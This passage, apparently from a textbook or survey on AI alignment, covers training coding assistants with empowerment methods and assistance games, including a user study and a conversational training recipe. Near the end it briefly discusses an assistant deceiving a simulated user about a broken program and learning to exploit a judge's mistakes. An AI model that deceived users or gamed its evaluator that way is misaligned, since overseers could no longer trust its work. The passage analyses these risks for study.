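Fourteen of the 18 programmers said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. Judging by the averages, they accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions and less text to correct. The reported results do not show whether the programmers solved more problems.

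The pretrained assistant in the building game followed a similar principle but was hardly any help. The approach probably works better for code, because code has more predictable stretches. A programmer who does not know how to solve the problem still gets little help, because the assistant is trained to stop at difficult decisions.

### Conversations as assistance games

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games that uses influence as a proxy for the human's reward. Their training does not solve the game in the usual sense, because the assistant does not infer a goal or learn from whether the program works. Their simulated test is closer to an assistance game, because the programmer knows the problem, the two players build a program over up to 50 rounds, and they succeed only if it passes all the test cases.

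One of their measures could even serve as the shared reward. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

where the tokens are those that the human reads and writes. If she reads 500 and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.86. Ellis and colleagues did not train on this score because doing so would require data from real interactions or an accurate human model.

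Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model on such a game directly, although they have not tested the method:

- The messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state.
- The reward parameter θ is a written description of a task, which only the simulated user sees.
- A language model plays the user, possibly after fine-tuning on real conversations.
- Another language model reads the task description and judges at the end whether the assistant has completed the task.

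For programming, θ could instead be a set of test cases.

This training would reward useful questions. Suppose a user asks for a list of names and is equally likely to want it sorted by first name or surname. An immediate answer is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If each extra exchange multiplies the reward by 0.95, asking first earns 0.95. Training on ratings of single replies gives the model less incentive to ask, because the benefit of a question comes only in a later reply.

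The game would also weaken the incentive to deceive. An assistant that convinced the simulated user that a broken program worked would still fail the judge's assessment. If some test cases were hidden from the user as well, the assistant would benefit from finding bugs she had missed. But the judge can also make mistakes, and training could teach the assistant to exploit them.

The chatbot experiments of Suh and colleagues (2026), described in the previous section, come close to this recipe. The trained assistant is an approximate best response in an assistance game with a fixed human model, to the extent that the training score measures how well the assistant achieves the user's hidden purpose. Whether people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one depended on fine-tuning the simulated user on real conversations, a step that Laidlaw and colleagues list as optional.
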